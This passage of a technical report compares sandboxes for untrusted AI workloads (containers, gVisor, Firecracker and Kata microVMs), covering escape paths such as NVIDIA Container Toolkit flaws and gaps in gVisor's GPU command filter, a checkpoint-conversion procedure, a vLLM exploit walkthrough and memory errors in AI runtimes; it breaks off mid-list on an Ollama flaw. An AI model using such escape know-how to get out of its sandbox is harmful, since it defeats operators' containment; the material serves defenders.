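Step 2 relies on namespaces, the kernel feature that gives a container its own view of files, processes and network connections. Capabilities, which affect step 3, divide root's powers into 41 separate permissions. Container software normally withholds most of them, so root in a container can't load a new driver into the kernel, for example. Control groups limit the container's memory and processor time.

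A strict filter in step 1 blocks more attacks but also breaks more programs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 different system calls. General-purpose filters are therefore loose. Docker's default filter allowed 361 system calls unconditionally in May 2026, according to *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026).

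The host's kernel performs all these checks and is also what they are meant to protect. To escape the container, an attacker needs only one exploitable bug, either in the kernel code that a permitted call can reach or in runc, the program that usually sets up the container. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted four CVEs in runc in the 24 months to May 2026, all of which could let a program escape. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 CVEs in the same period, though only some are reachable from a container.

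Software built on containers can also turn the protections off. Daytona, a product for running AI-generated code, starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which disables the default filter. Operators can't turn the filter back on without changing Daytona's source code.

### Opening a file in gVisor

gVisor intercepts the program's call and passes it to the Sentry, its user-space kernel. The Sentry has its own version of Linux's file, process and network functions. If the file exists only inside the sandbox, as many temporary files do, the Sentry opens it without involving the host's files.

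Opening a file on the host takes more steps. In gVisor's original design, the Sentry could not open host files, so it asked a separate process called the Gofer to open them and pass back descriptors. Each request to the Gofer took time, so in 2023 gVisor's developers added directfs, which is now on by default. According to Edera, which sells a competing sandbox, the Gofer now gives the Sentry descriptors for the container's folders, and the Sentry makes the file calls itself. A compromised Sentry can therefore make more kinds of calls to the host. gVisor's *Security Model* notes that the Sentry cannot open host files when directfs is off.

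To reach the host's kernel, an attacker has to take over the Sentry and then exploit a second bug through the system calls that the Sentry is allowed to make to the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 84 such calls. gVisor's developers point out that the Sentry and Linux share no code, so one bug is unlikely to affect both. gVisor's *GPU Support* page gives the example of CVE-2022-0185, a Linux flaw that allowed container escapes. The attack depends on system calls that the Sentry handles itself and is not allowed to make to the host. In the 24 months that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined, gVisor had three CVEs, and none was an escape to the host.

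### Opening a file in a microVM

In a microVM, the program's call goes to a guest kernel, a complete Linux kernel inside the virtual machine. The guest kernel looks up the path in its own file system and returns a descriptor. It involves the host only if it needs data not already in its memory.

To read a file from disk for a program in a microVM, the guest kernel requests numbered blocks from its virtual disk. The processor leaves the virtual machine, and KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, passes the request to the virtual machine monitor, a program on the host. The monitor reads the blocks from a large disk image on the host. The host's kernel never has to interpret the guest program's file path.

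Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor that Amazon released in 2018, emulates only a network card, disks, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. QEMU, an older general-purpose monitor, emulates more than 40 devices. In 2020 Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust, while QEMU had over 1.4 million lines of code. Agache and colleagues at Amazon chose virtual disks over sharing the host's folders because file systems are large and complex, so sharing them would expose more of the host's kernel.

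A helper program, the jailer, restricts Firecracker before the guest starts. It gives Firecracker its own namespaces, removes its privileges and applies a system call filter, which allowed 55 calls in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test. To reach the host, an attacker must normally take over the guest kernel, exploit a bug in Firecracker and then get past these restrictions. A bug in KVM could provide a shorter route, because KVM runs in the host's kernel.

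Firecracker's record worsened in 2026, with two flaws that cross the boundary to the host. One let a guest write outside the permitted memory through a virtual PCI device, a device type Firecracker did not support in 2020. The other, in the jailer, could let an attacker overwrite host files. Nobody has published a complete takeover using either. In May 2026, Cloud Hypervisor, a similar monitor, had a memory flaw in its virtual disk that could lead to a full escape, according to its advisory.

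### Kata Containers and Kubernetes

Kubernetes groups containers that work together into pods. Kata Containers starts a virtual machine for each pod and runs the pod's containers as processes inside it, so developers can keep their existing container images. Containers in the same pod share a guest kernel, so the virtual machine does not protect them from each other. Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation*, a guide to running AI agents on Kubernetes, explains that an operator selects Kata or gVisor by setting one field in the pod's description.

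Kata can use several monitors, including QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor, Firecracker and its own default, Dragonball. With most of them, it can share host folders through virtio-fs. The guest kernel sends each file request to software on the host, which opens the file. This is convenient, but it gives an attacker a larger interface to probe than a virtual disk does. Firecracker does not support folder sharing, so Kata has to supply files to it on a virtual disk.

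### Does an extra kernel reduce the attack surface?

van Rijn and Rellermeyer (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms*, reached a surprising result. gVisor and Kata made more calls to the host's kernel than ordinary containers did, and so had a larger attack surface by the measure they used. They concluded that any security advantage must come from having several layers of defence.

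Andronchik and Lokhmakov's later figures help to explain this. When they repeatedly ran a short Python data task, gVisor made about 1.3 million host calls and the ordinary container about 0.9 million. But gVisor used 41 kinds of call, compared with 62 for the container and only 13 for Firecracker. The number of kinds matters more than the total, because repeating a call exposes little new kernel code. An attacker inside gVisor also can't choose the details of the host calls without first compromising the Sentry.

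### Start time and memory

Published start times vary widely because researchers start and stop timing at different points. Agache and colleagues used an Amazon server with 48 processor cores and measured how long Firecracker took to get a stripped-down guest kernel to the point of running its first program. van Rijn and Rellermeyer objected that this leaves out work before and after the kernel starts. They timed each platform from launch to exit, 300 times per platform, on a server with two AMD processors.

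In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) of Edera timed the complete start of a container, including the software that manages it. They reported averages of five runs on an eight-core machine with 16 GB of memory. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* page gives approximate figures for Google's Kubernetes service, which uses Kata with Cloud Hypervisor.

| Source | Ordinary container | gVisor | Firecracker | Kata |
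|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agache and colleagues, 2020 | – | – | Under 125 ms | – |
| van Rijn and Rellermeyer, 2021 | About 100 ms | About 190 ms | About 350 ms | About 600 ms |
| Moore and Zenla, 2025 | 572 ms | 684 ms | 2,422 ms | 1,913 ms |
| Google Cloud, current documentation | – | Under 200 ms | – | 1–2 s |

gVisor consistently adds about a tenth of a second to an ordinary container's start, while a microVM can add one or two seconds once the clock includes the container software. Operators can hide the delay by starting machines in advance, as Amazon does. They can also restore a saved copy of a machine that has already started. *Nanvix* (2026), a research operating system that restores such copies with Cloud Hypervisor, started programs 6 to 11 times faster than gVisor and another specialised system.

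Published figures for microVM memory overhead don't all include the guest kernel. Agache and colleagues measured about 3 MB for each Firecracker machine, 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU, excluding the guest kernel's memory. *Quark* (2023) included it and measured 184.3 MB for a minimal container under Kata with QEMU. Google Cloud reserves 130 MiB and a quarter of a processor core for each microVM pod. gVisor has no fixed reservation, and its memory use grows with the number of files and connections a program opens.

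### Why computation loses little and file-heavy loading loses more

A program that multiplies matrices rarely makes a system call. gVisor runs the program's instructions directly on the processor, and so does a virtual machine on hardware that supports virtualisation. In Moore and Zenla's four-thread search for prime numbers, the speeds of Docker, gVisor and Kata were within 0.4 per cent of each other. Firecracker ran at half their speed, probably because the container software that launched it did not make good use of the four virtual processors.

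Programs that make many system calls slow down more in gVisor, because intercepting each call takes time. Bogomolov (2023) introduced a faster interception method, now the default, in *Releasing Systrap*, but some delay remains. With this method, Moore and Zenla found that a web server test still took 220 milliseconds in gVisor, compared with 15 in Docker. Virtual machines avoid this delay because the guest kernel handles system calls inside the virtual machine. In Moore and Zenla's study, Kata and Firecracker both created new processes faster than Docker.

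Loading a model can involve many file operations before any arithmetic begins. Google Cloud lists Python programs with many imports among the workloads most affected by gVisor's file overhead. If gVisor added 10 microseconds to each file operation, importing libraries that required 100,000 operations would take an extra second. Reading a 10 GB weight file in 1 MB pieces takes only about 10,000 operations, which would add a tenth of a second, plus the time to move the data.

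Measurements of file access have changed as the software has improved:

- **2020:** Firecracker could perform about 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of 340,000, because it handled them one at a time. Agache and colleagues expected to fix this.
- **2021:** van Rijn and Rellermeyer found that gVisor and Kata reached at best half the disk speed of other platforms. Both used an old protocol designed for files on a network. Kata was about as fast as QEMU when it used virtio-fs instead.
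- **2023:** gVisor (2023) reported that directfs more than doubled the speed of looking up a file's details, a test that exaggerates the benefit to ordinary programs.
- **2026:** *Caging the Agents* (2026), a report on AI agents in healthcare, put gVisor's slowdown at roughly 20 to 40 per cent for reading files from start to finish.

Disk tests are easy to get wrong because the host may already have the file in memory. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, a user asked gVisor's mailing list why gVisor appeared five to six times faster than an ordinary container. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer left gVisor out of one test because its reads kept coming from a cache. An operator should time the actual model load with an empty cache and with a full one.

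### Converting an untrusted checkpoint

Suppose a company needs a model that exists only as a pickle checkpoint. It can open the file once in a sandbox, save the weights as safetensors, and use only the copy from then on. With gVisor installed as a Docker runtime, the main command might be:

```
docker run --rm --runtime=runsc --network=none --memory=32g --cpus=4 \
  -v /srv/in:/in:ro -v /srv/out:/out converter
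```

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. A separate program downloads the checkpoint to `/srv/in`. This program may hold an access token for the model hub, because it never loads the pickle.
2. The operator starts the sandbox from an image, here called `converter`, that already contains PyTorch and the safetensors library. The sandbox can read the input folder and write to the output folder. It has no network connection, access tokens or home folder from the host.
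3. The converter opens the checkpoint with torch.load, in weights-only mode if the file permits it. It then takes the named tensors and writes them to a safetensors file.
4. The sandbox ends when the conversion finishes or reaches a time limit, and the operator deletes it. The next checkpoint gets a new sandbox.
5. A program outside the sandbox accepts one ordinary file from `/srv/out` and checks it with the safetensors reader. It also compares the tensors' names and shapes with those the model's architecture requires.

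The time limit and a size limit on the output folder need separate settings. The operator should avoid gVisor's quick test command, `runsc do`, which by default lets the sandbox read the host's entire file system. Turning off the network also blocks access to cloud metadata services, which programs can query for information about the machine and sometimes for credentials. Google Cloud warns that pods in its microVMs can reach cluster metadata unless the operator blocks the connection.

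With Firecracker, the operator would attach the checkpoint on a read-only disk and provide a blank disk for the result. The converter can write the safetensors bytes directly to the blank disk, without a file system. A program on the host can then get the length of the data from the header, read exactly that many bytes and check them. This avoids mounting the disk on the host, where a corrupt file system written by malicious code could exploit the host's kernel.

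A malicious checkpoint could still do several things:

- **Change the weights.** Its code controls the converter, so it can write any numbers it likes, including weights that make the model misbehave in certain situations. Checks that run inside the same sandbox are worthless for this reason.
- **Attack the program that reads the result.** It could write a malformed header, or leave a symbolic link that points to a private file on the host. Step 5 should reject both.
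- **Hide data in the output.** It could copy anything readable in the sandbox into the weights, and the data would leak if the company published the model. The input folder should therefore contain only the one checkpoint.
- **Waste resources.** It could use all the memory, processor time and disk space that the limits allow.
- **Learn about the host.** Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested for 28 identifying details and found that 10 were visible in Daytona's container, including disk serial numbers, compared with two in gVisor and none in a Firecracker product. Timing can reveal more. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains that gVisor sandboxes started from the same image may share files in the host's memory, which lets one sandbox infer another's activity.
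- **Try to escape.** An unknown flaw in the sandbox could still give it the host, so the conversion machine should hold no valuable data or credentials.

### Choosing a sandbox

A microVM is a reasonable choice for a conversion that runs for several minutes, if the hardware supports one, because a second of start time adds little to the total. Many cloud machines are themselves virtual machines, and running a microVM inside one requires nested virtualisation. A physical server avoids this requirement, but Moore and Zenla note that one from Amazon costs over $4 an hour, compared with less than one cent for the smallest virtual machine. gVisor needs no virtualisation support, so it is easier to add to an existing cluster.

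*SideKernel* (2026) describes rapid growth in sandboxes for AI coding agents but finds that most users still run these agents directly on their own machines, without a sandbox.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM (Firecracker or Kata) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that handles the program's calls | The host's | The Sentry | A guest Linux kernel |
| What an attacker must normally break | The host's kernel or runc | The Sentry, then the host's kernel | The guest kernel, then the monitor and its restrictions, or KVM |
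| Main cost | Very little | Slower system calls and file operations | Longer start and more memory per machine |
| Compatibility | Most Linux programs | Programs that use only the functions gVisor has reimplemented; some GPUs | Nearly all Linux programs; needs virtualisation support; GPU access depends on the monitor and platform |
| Known users | AWS Lambda before its move to Firecracker, to separate one customer's functions | Google Kubernetes Engine | Firecracker: AWS Lambda and Fargate. Kata: Google Kubernetes Engine and Red Hat OpenShift sandboxed containers |

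## Isolating workloads that need a GPU

A company can convert a checkpoint without a GPU, but serving a large model usually requires one. A sandbox for serving has to let an untrusted program use the GPU's driver, part of which runs inside the host's kernel. On Linux, a program sends commands to NVIDIA's driver by making `ioctl` system calls on special files such as `/dev/nvidia0`. Each call carries a command number and often a block of parameters that only the driver can interpret.

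This weakens a sandbox in two ways. First, gVisor has no replacement for NVIDIA's driver, so the commands must reach the real one, and flaws in that driver are common. gVisor's design document *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) notes that NVIDIA publishes driver vulnerabilities in fairly large batches every three to four months. Second, a GPU can read and write the computer's memory without involving the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). A program that misdirects the GPU could therefore get around the processor's memory protection.

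### Why an ordinary GPU container is a weak boundary

A container that uses a GPU needs the device files and libraries that match the host's driver. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds both while the container starts. It runs with high privileges on the host and handles files from the container image before all the container's restrictions take effect. An attacker can therefore try to influence the toolkit through a malicious image. Researchers at Wiz found two ways to do this.

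In the first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit checked the location of certain libraries in the image, but a malicious image could change what was there before the toolkit used it. According to Wiz, the host's whole file system could then appear inside the container. The attacker could only read the files, but could take over the host through the service that controls Docker. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes container escapes at two cloud companies, Replicate and DigitalOcean. At some providers, the flaw exposed a Kubernetes cluster that several customers shared.

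NVIDIA released a fix in version 1.16.2, but its security team later found that the fix was incomplete. The remaining problem became CVE-2025-23359, and version 1.17.4 fixed both vulnerabilities. According to NVIDIA's description in GCVE (2025), the second fix changed a default so that the toolkit no longer places the affected libraries from the image in the container's standard library folder.

The second flaw Wiz reported, CVE-2025-23266, involved a helper program that the toolkit ran on the host. The helper inherited environment variables from the container image, which can determine which code a program loads. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a malicious image could thus run code as root on the host. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) gives the same cause. NVIDIA scored the flaw 9.0,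 according to GCVE (2025), and fixed it in version 1.17.8. Operators who could not upgrade immediately could turn off the helper. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* reports Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37 per cent of cloud environments.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* page rates the flaw "Important" instead of "Critical" because an attacker needs some access to the machine first. That is reasonable for a company that runs only its own containers. In a cloud service that accepts customers' containers, every customer already has that access.

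gVisor did not fully protect its users from the first flaw. Wiz confirmed that host files could appear inside a gVisor sandbox too, although its method of taking over the host needed changes to work there. The toolkit does its work outside the sandbox, so a sandbox around the finished container cannot contain a mistake in the toolkit.

The Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer way to add GPUs to containers, bypasses the code behind the 2024 flaw. NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support* says CDI has been the default on Kubernetes since version 25.10 of its GPU Operator, which installs and manages GPU software on a cluster. gVisor's GPU guide still lists only the toolkit's older "legacy" mode as supported. gVisor's *feat(nvproxy): support nvidia-container-runtime csv mode*, a change submitted in March 2026, adds code for newer modes.

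### How gVisor forwards GPU commands

nvproxy is the part of gVisor that gives a sandboxed program access to an NVIDIA GPU. Operators have to turn it on. Suppose PyTorch is running in a sandbox and needs GPU memory:

1. PyTorch's GPU library opens a device file. The Sentry, gVisor's user-space kernel, offers only `/dev/nvidiactl`, `/dev/nvidia-uvm` and one numbered file for each GPU. It opens the matching file on the host.
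2. The library sends a command to allocate memory. The Sentry looks for the command in its list for the installed driver version and rejects it if it is missing.
3. The Sentry copies the parameters, and any data they point to, into its own memory. It replaces the program's memory addresses and file descriptors with its own.
4. The Sentry sends the command to the host's driver. A seccomp filter checks the command number, which also limits an attacker who has taken over the Sentry.
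5. The driver carries out the command, and the Sentry copies the result back to the program.
6. The library maps memory that it shares with the GPU. Most later communication goes through this memory without involving the Sentry.

nvproxy offers no access to the device files for controlling displays or managing hardware partitions of a GPU. By default it permits only the driver functions for computation and basic management. An operator can add graphics and video, but each addition exposes more of the host's driver. gVisor's developers compiled the list of commands by running many GPU programs and recording what they used, so a harmless but unusual program can fail.

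The filter in step 4 has a significant gap because it can read a command's number but not parameters stored in memory. One permitted command, NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL, has many subcommands, and its parameters specify which one to run. An attacker who controls the Sentry could therefore send subcommands that the Sentry would normally refuse.

nvproxy also depends closely on the driver's version. NVIDIA can change the layout of the parameters in any release, and a Sentry that assumed the wrong layout could copy the wrong data. Each gVisor release therefore supports a fixed list of driver versions, which follows the versions available in Google Kubernetes Engine. Operators can force gVisor to treat an unlisted driver as a listed one, but its developers reject bug reports from people who do this. When NVIDIA fixes a security flaw, someone who runs gVisor independently may have to wait for a gVisor release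 before installing the new driver. Google makes sure that the default and latest drivers for each supported GPU work on its own service.

Google Cloud cautions that its gVisor service, GKE Sandbox, "doesn't mitigate all NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities". An attack fails if it needs a command that nvproxy does not implement, but if nvproxy forwards the command, the attack reaches the host's kernel much as it would from an ordinary container. gVisor's developers therefore tell users to install driver updates promptly, with or without the sandbox. The sandbox still protects against flaws elsewhere in Linux.

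gVisor adds no separation between programs that share a GPU. Its developers listed this as outside the project's goals in 2023, and nvproxy does not check the memory areas that a program gives the GPU for DMA. Google Cloud advises against using GKE Sandbox with time-sharing, in which several pods take turns on one GPU.

GKE Sandbox also lacks support for RDMA, which some clusters use to give network cards direct access to GPU memory. The older V100 and P100 GPUs do not work either, because they need NVIDIA's proprietary driver and nvproxy supports only the open-source one.

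### Passing a GPU to a virtual machine

GPU passthrough gives a virtual machine direct control of a physical GPU. With Kata Containers, the NVIDIA driver then runs in the guest kernel instead of the host kernel. An attacker who exploits a driver flaw takes over the guest kernel but still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host.

The host must first detach the GPU from the NVIDIA driver and attach it to vfio-pci, a Linux driver that lets another program operate the device. CloudRift's *GPU Virtualization with VFIO, NVIDIA AI Enterprise, and AMD SR-IOV* calls NVIDIA's driver "notoriously sticky" because the host must release the GPU completely before vfio-pci can claim it. Monitoring software can interfere, so Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* recommends disabling NVIDIA's monitoring service. Newer versions of that service can release a GPU automatically.

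An IOMMU, a hardware unit that controls devices' access to memory, makes passthrough safe enough to use. The guest controls the GPU, so malicious code in the guest could program the GPU to write to any memory address. The IOMMU translates each address the GPU uses and blocks access to memory that does not belong to the virtual machine. NVIDIA's Kubernetes driver will not start with passthrough enabled if the host has no active IOMMU.

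Some devices can exchange data without going through the IOMMU, for example when they sit behind the same bridge. The *VFIO* page of the Linux kernel documentation explains that Linux therefore puts devices into groups, each of which it can isolate from all other devices. All the devices in a group must go to the same virtual machine, or one customer's device could reach another's. On machines with several GPUs, the fast direct links between GPUs need separate controls, which NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software provides.

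The provider has to reset the GPU before giving it to another customer. A reset stops unfinished work and returns the device to a known state. It does not guarantee that the GPU's memory is empty, so the provider should also confirm that the driver or a separate tool has erased it. Passthrough makes this more important because the previous customer had direct control of the device.

Plain passthrough assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which is wasteful if a small model uses a fraction of its memory. There are several ways to divide a GPU:

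| Method | How it divides the GPU | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | Programs take turns | Little isolation on the GPU |
| Software limits, such as HAMi-core | Software restricts each program's share of memory and computation | Works on more kinds of GPU, but the hardware does not enforce the division |
| NVIDIA vGPU | The GPU appears as several virtual devices, and each goes to a different virtual machine | Needs support in the GPU and the host's software |
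| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Hardware gives each partition its own memory and processing units | Only on high-end data-centre GPUs |

Cozystack's *Running VMs with GPU Passthrough and vGPU* describes the vGPU method, and *GPU-Virt-Bench* (VG and PS, 2025) compares hardware partitions with software limits. For customers who don't trust each other, giving each a whole GPU is easiest to reason about, and MIG is a better compromise than time-sharing.

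### Firecracker's position

Firecracker had no GPU passthrough in mid-2026. Northflank's *GPU sandboxes* attributes this to a decision to keep the software small and hard to attack. Version 1.13 added support for PCI, the standard for connecting devices such as GPUs to a computer, but Firecracker used it only for virtual devices.

This may change, as ShadowCurse (2026) began work on passthrough in Firecracker's repository in April 2026. The proposed documentation requires an IOMMU and gives GPUs as an example of a device that a microVM could control. A microVM with such a device could not be saved and restored, because Firecracker cannot read the device's internal state. The proposal was still open in June. Version 1.16.0, released that month, let operators attach virtual disks and network cards to a running microVM but did not include passthrough.

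Kata users who need a GPU can choose another virtual machine monitor. Cloud Hypervisor supports passthrough, and in 2026 it added support for Linux's newer passthrough interface. NVIDIA publishes a Kubernetes plugin for passthrough devices and updated it in August 2026.

The following table compares what an attacker who already controls the workload or its container image could reach by exploiting flaws in different parts of the system.

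| Location of the flaw | Ordinary GPU container | gVisor with nvproxy | Kata with passthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, outside the GPU driver | Host | Usually nothing | Guest kernel |
| NVIDIA driver, in a command that nvproxy forwards | Host | Host | Guest kernel |
| NVIDIA driver, in a command that nvproxy refuses | Host | Nothing | Guest kernel |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Host | Possibly the host | Guest, if the toolkit runs there |
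| Virtual machine monitor or Linux's passthrough code | Not used | Not used | Possibly the host |

Passthrough protects better against driver flaws, but gVisor is easier to deploy because the operator does not have to reassign the GPU or run a virtual machine.

### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing protects the workload from the host, the reverse of what the sandboxes described so far do. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the cloud provider's staff and software cannot read it. Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend this protection to data that the virtual machine sends to the GPU. Before sending any data, a customer can also use remote attestation to check a signed measurement of the software that has started.

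Encryption does not protect users' prompts from an attacker who exploits a bug to take over the inference server, because the attacker's code then runs inside the protected area, where the prompts are readable. Attestation can confirm that the machine started a particular version of vLLM, but that version may have a flaw.

Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential AI services, runs the inference server in gVisor inside a confidential virtual machine. The server can communicate only with the GPU and a program that encrypts its traffic. The company considers it impractical to review each new version of servers such as vLLM and Triton, so it uses gVisor to keep the server from leaking users' data.

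The encryption adds overhead, mainly when data moves between the processor and the GPU. Tinfoil (2026) runs all its customers' models under confidential computing and says the overhead affects every token. NVIDIA claims "nearly identical throughput" for its Blackwell GPUs with encryption on. Tinfoil found no public measurements to support that claim before it published its own benchmarks in June 2026.

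### Inference speed and start time

gVisor should slow GPU inference very little once a model has loaded. Perot (2023), in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, explains that programs need few system calls to send work to the GPU, and that most communication uses shared memory. gVisor adds no overhead there, because the program accesses the memory directly. gVisor's GPU guide calls the overhead "negligible" but gives no figures for tokens per second. Work on the processor, such as handling web requests and decoding images, still incurs gVisor's usual delays.

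Passthrough should also run at close to full speed, since the guest's driver operates the GPU directly. The Firecracker proposal calls the performance "near-native", but again gives no inference benchmark. Operators who need a precise figure can get one by running their own model with and without the sandbox, using the same driver, batch size and prompts.

Start time matters more for services that create a new sandbox for each job, but even for them, gVisor's extra tenth of a second is unlikely to matter. Northflank, which runs customers' code in sandboxes, reports that its sandboxes start in about one to two seconds, but it does not give a separate figure for GPU machines.

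Passthrough can add work that a CPU-only microVM avoids. The host usually has to keep all the guest's memory in place, because the GPU may access any part of it, and the guest has to start the NVIDIA driver. If the monitor can't save the GPU's state, operators also can't count on avoiding the startup delay by restoring a saved VM.

Model size often affects start time more than the sandbox does. At five gigabytes per second, 140 gigabytes of weights take 28 seconds to load, so a sandbox that adds two seconds lengthens the wait by about 7 per cent. A two-gigabyte model loads in 0.4 seconds at the same speed, so the same two seconds would make its start six times as long.

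### Which services offer GPU sandboxes

Many companies that sell sandboxes for untrusted code do not offer GPUs inside them. Northflank's 2026 comparison links this to Firecracker, which several of its competitors use. Northflank has an interest in the comparison because GPU support is one of its selling points.

| Service | GPU in the sandbox | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Google Kubernetes Engine, with GKE Sandbox | Yes | gVisor |
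| Google Compute Engine | Yes | Passthrough to ordinary virtual machines |
| Modal | Yes | gVisor |
| Northflank | Yes | Kata with passthrough, or gVisor where the host does not support nested virtualisation |
| Edgeless Systems | Yes | gVisor inside a confidential virtual machine |
| E2B, Fly.io Sprites and Vercel Sandbox | No | Firecracker |

Northflank customers use the same interface for both methods, so they should ask which one applies to their machines. Google charges nothing extra for gVisor on GPU workloads.

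### A malicious video sent to vLLM

CVE-2026-22778 shows how several controls can limit the damage from a single attack. When vLLM serves a model that accepts video, it fetches videos from URLs that users supply and passes them to a decoding library. The decoder had a memory error that a malicious video could trigger. A separate flaw made vLLM's error messages reveal a memory address, which helped an attacker get around the memory randomization that normally makes such errors hard to exploit.

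Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* page scores the combined flaw 9.8 because an attacker could take over the server without an account. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) lists vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 as vulnerable, but only if they serve a video model. Setting an API key did not prevent the attack, because one route processed the video before checking the key.

Suppose a company runs vLLM 0.14.0 with a video model. The server runs as a non-root user inside gVisor and has no cloud credentials. An egress filter limits its outgoing connections to two approved video sites.

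The egress filter may stop the attack at the start by blocking the server from downloading a video from the attacker's own site. An attacker who can upload the video to an approved site gets past this, but the filter would still keep malicious code from downloading more tools or sending stolen data directly to the attacker's computer. The server must still answer its users, however, and an attacker may be able to put data in those answers. The company has to enforce the filter outside the sandbox, where the compromised server cannot change it.

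Running vLLM as a non-root user prevents the malicious code from replacing system programs in the container or using powers reserved for root. The code can still read everything that vLLM can read, including the weights and users' prompts, and send commands to the GPU, because vLLM needs that permission.

Without cloud credentials, the attacker cannot use the server's identity to open the company's storage or rent more machines. The egress filter should also block the cloud provider's metadata service, which might otherwise supply new credentials. Any key that vLLM needs, such as a token for downloading models, remains exposed.

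gVisor keeps the attacker away from most of the host's kernel, so a typical Linux flaw would not lead to the host or to other customers' containers. A flaw in a GPU command that nvproxy forwards still could. If the company used Kata with passthrough instead, that driver flaw would give the attacker only the guest kernel.

None of the four controls protects the users of the compromised server from each other. The attacker can read their prompts as they arrive, change the model's answers or stop the service. The company has to upgrade to vLLM 0.14.1 or later to remove the flaw, and until then it can avoid the attack by taking the video model offline.

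## Memory errors in AI runtimes and how they are prevented

Python inference servers run on native code, including tensor libraries such as PyTorch and video decoders like the one that exposed vLLM to attack. Image and video decoders are mostly C and C++ libraries, and developers usually write GPU kernels for NVIDIA chips in CUDA, the company's extension of C++. llama.cpp uses C++ to parse GGUF files and split text into tokens, and OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) records a memory flaw in its tokenizer.

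Four kinds of mistake matter most in this code:

- **Out-of-bounds access:** a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. A read can reveal secrets, and a write can give an attacker control of the program.
- **Use after free:** a program gives up a piece of memory but continues to use it, although something else may now be stored there.
- **Integer overflow:** a result needs more bits than the program has reserved for it, so the highest bits disappear. This is not a memory error in itself, but it often causes one by producing a wrong size or position.
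- **Data race:** two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, use the same memory without coordination, and at least one of them changes it.

### A buffer size that wraps to zero

Suppose the header of a model file declares 2⁶² numbers of four bytes each. The true size is 2⁶² × 4 = 2⁶⁴ bytes. The largest number that fits in 64 bits is 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the result wraps to zero. A careless loader written in C++ would then do the following:

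1. It checks that the file contains at least zero bytes of data, which is true of every file.
2. It sets aside a buffer of zero bytes.
3. It copies numbers from the file into the buffer, up to the declared count. The first write is already out of bounds.

C++ gives no warning at any of these steps. In Rust, the outcome depends on how the developer builds the program. A debug build, meant for testing, stops at the multiplication. A release build, the faster version that people normally use, wraps to zero by default, as C++ does. But an ordinary Rust slice, a view of a series of elements, includes its own length, and Rust checks each position against that length. The write to the first element of an empty buffer fails this check, and the program panics, stopping with an error.

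A panic can still take a server offline. The developer can avoid one by using `checked_mul`, a multiplication that reports an overflow instead of returning a wrong number. The loader can then reject the file and keep running.

| Program | Multiplication | First write | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | Wraps to zero | Out of bounds | Corrupted memory |
| Rust, debug build | Panics | Never happens | Crash |
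| Rust, release build, ordinary slice | Wraps to zero | Fails the bounds check | Crash |
| Rust with `checked_mul` | Reports an overflow | Never happens | The loader rejects the file |

*Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* describes a 128-byte file that passed all the checks in a C++ reader for safetensors files. Hugging Face's Rust library rejects such files because it uses `checked_mul` to detect overflow. It lacked this check until the Trail of Bits audit in 2023, so using Rust had not been enough to make its developers include it.

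### Ownership, borrowing and unsafe code

Rust prevents use-after-free errors and data races mainly through compile-time checks. Each value has one owner, and Rust frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, and the compiler ensures that no reference outlives the value. At any one time, the compiler allows either several read-only references to a value or a single reference that can change it.

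Suppose one thread of an inference server deletes a cache entry while another is reading it. A C++ compiler accepts this program, and the second thread may then read another user's data. The Rust compiler rejects it until the developer adds a lock or another mechanism that keeps the entry in memory during the read.

Most of Ollama is written in Go, which checks the bounds of slices. Go prevents use after free with a garbage collector, which frees memory only when nothing refers to it. The Go compiler does not rule out data races.

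Some code, such as code that controls hardware, cannot follow Rust's rules. Developers put this code in blocks marked `unsafe`, where they can use raw pointers (memory addresses without a length) and call functions written in other languages. Most of Rust's other checks still apply inside these blocks, but the compiler cannot check what a C function or CUDA kernel does with the addresses it receives.

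OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0217* describes an out-of-bounds read in tract, a Rust library for running models. The library multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking for overflow, which let a malicious file make it read neighbouring memory. Safe Rust would have stopped that read, so unsafe code must have been involved. The developers had already added a size check to one way of loading tensors but had missed this one.

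### How Bleeding Llama arose in a Go program

In February 2026 the data security company Cyera told Ollama's developers that a stranger could read the memory of any Ollama server within reach. The flaw, CVE-2026-7482, has a severity score of 9.1. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) traces it to quantization, the conversion of a model's weights to a number format that normally takes up less space. When a user uploaded a GGUF file and asked for a conversion, Ollama handled each tensor as follows:

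1. It multiplied the dimensions in the file's header to get the number of elements.
2. It tried to read that much data from the file. If the file ended early, Go's reading function returned the shorter data without an error.
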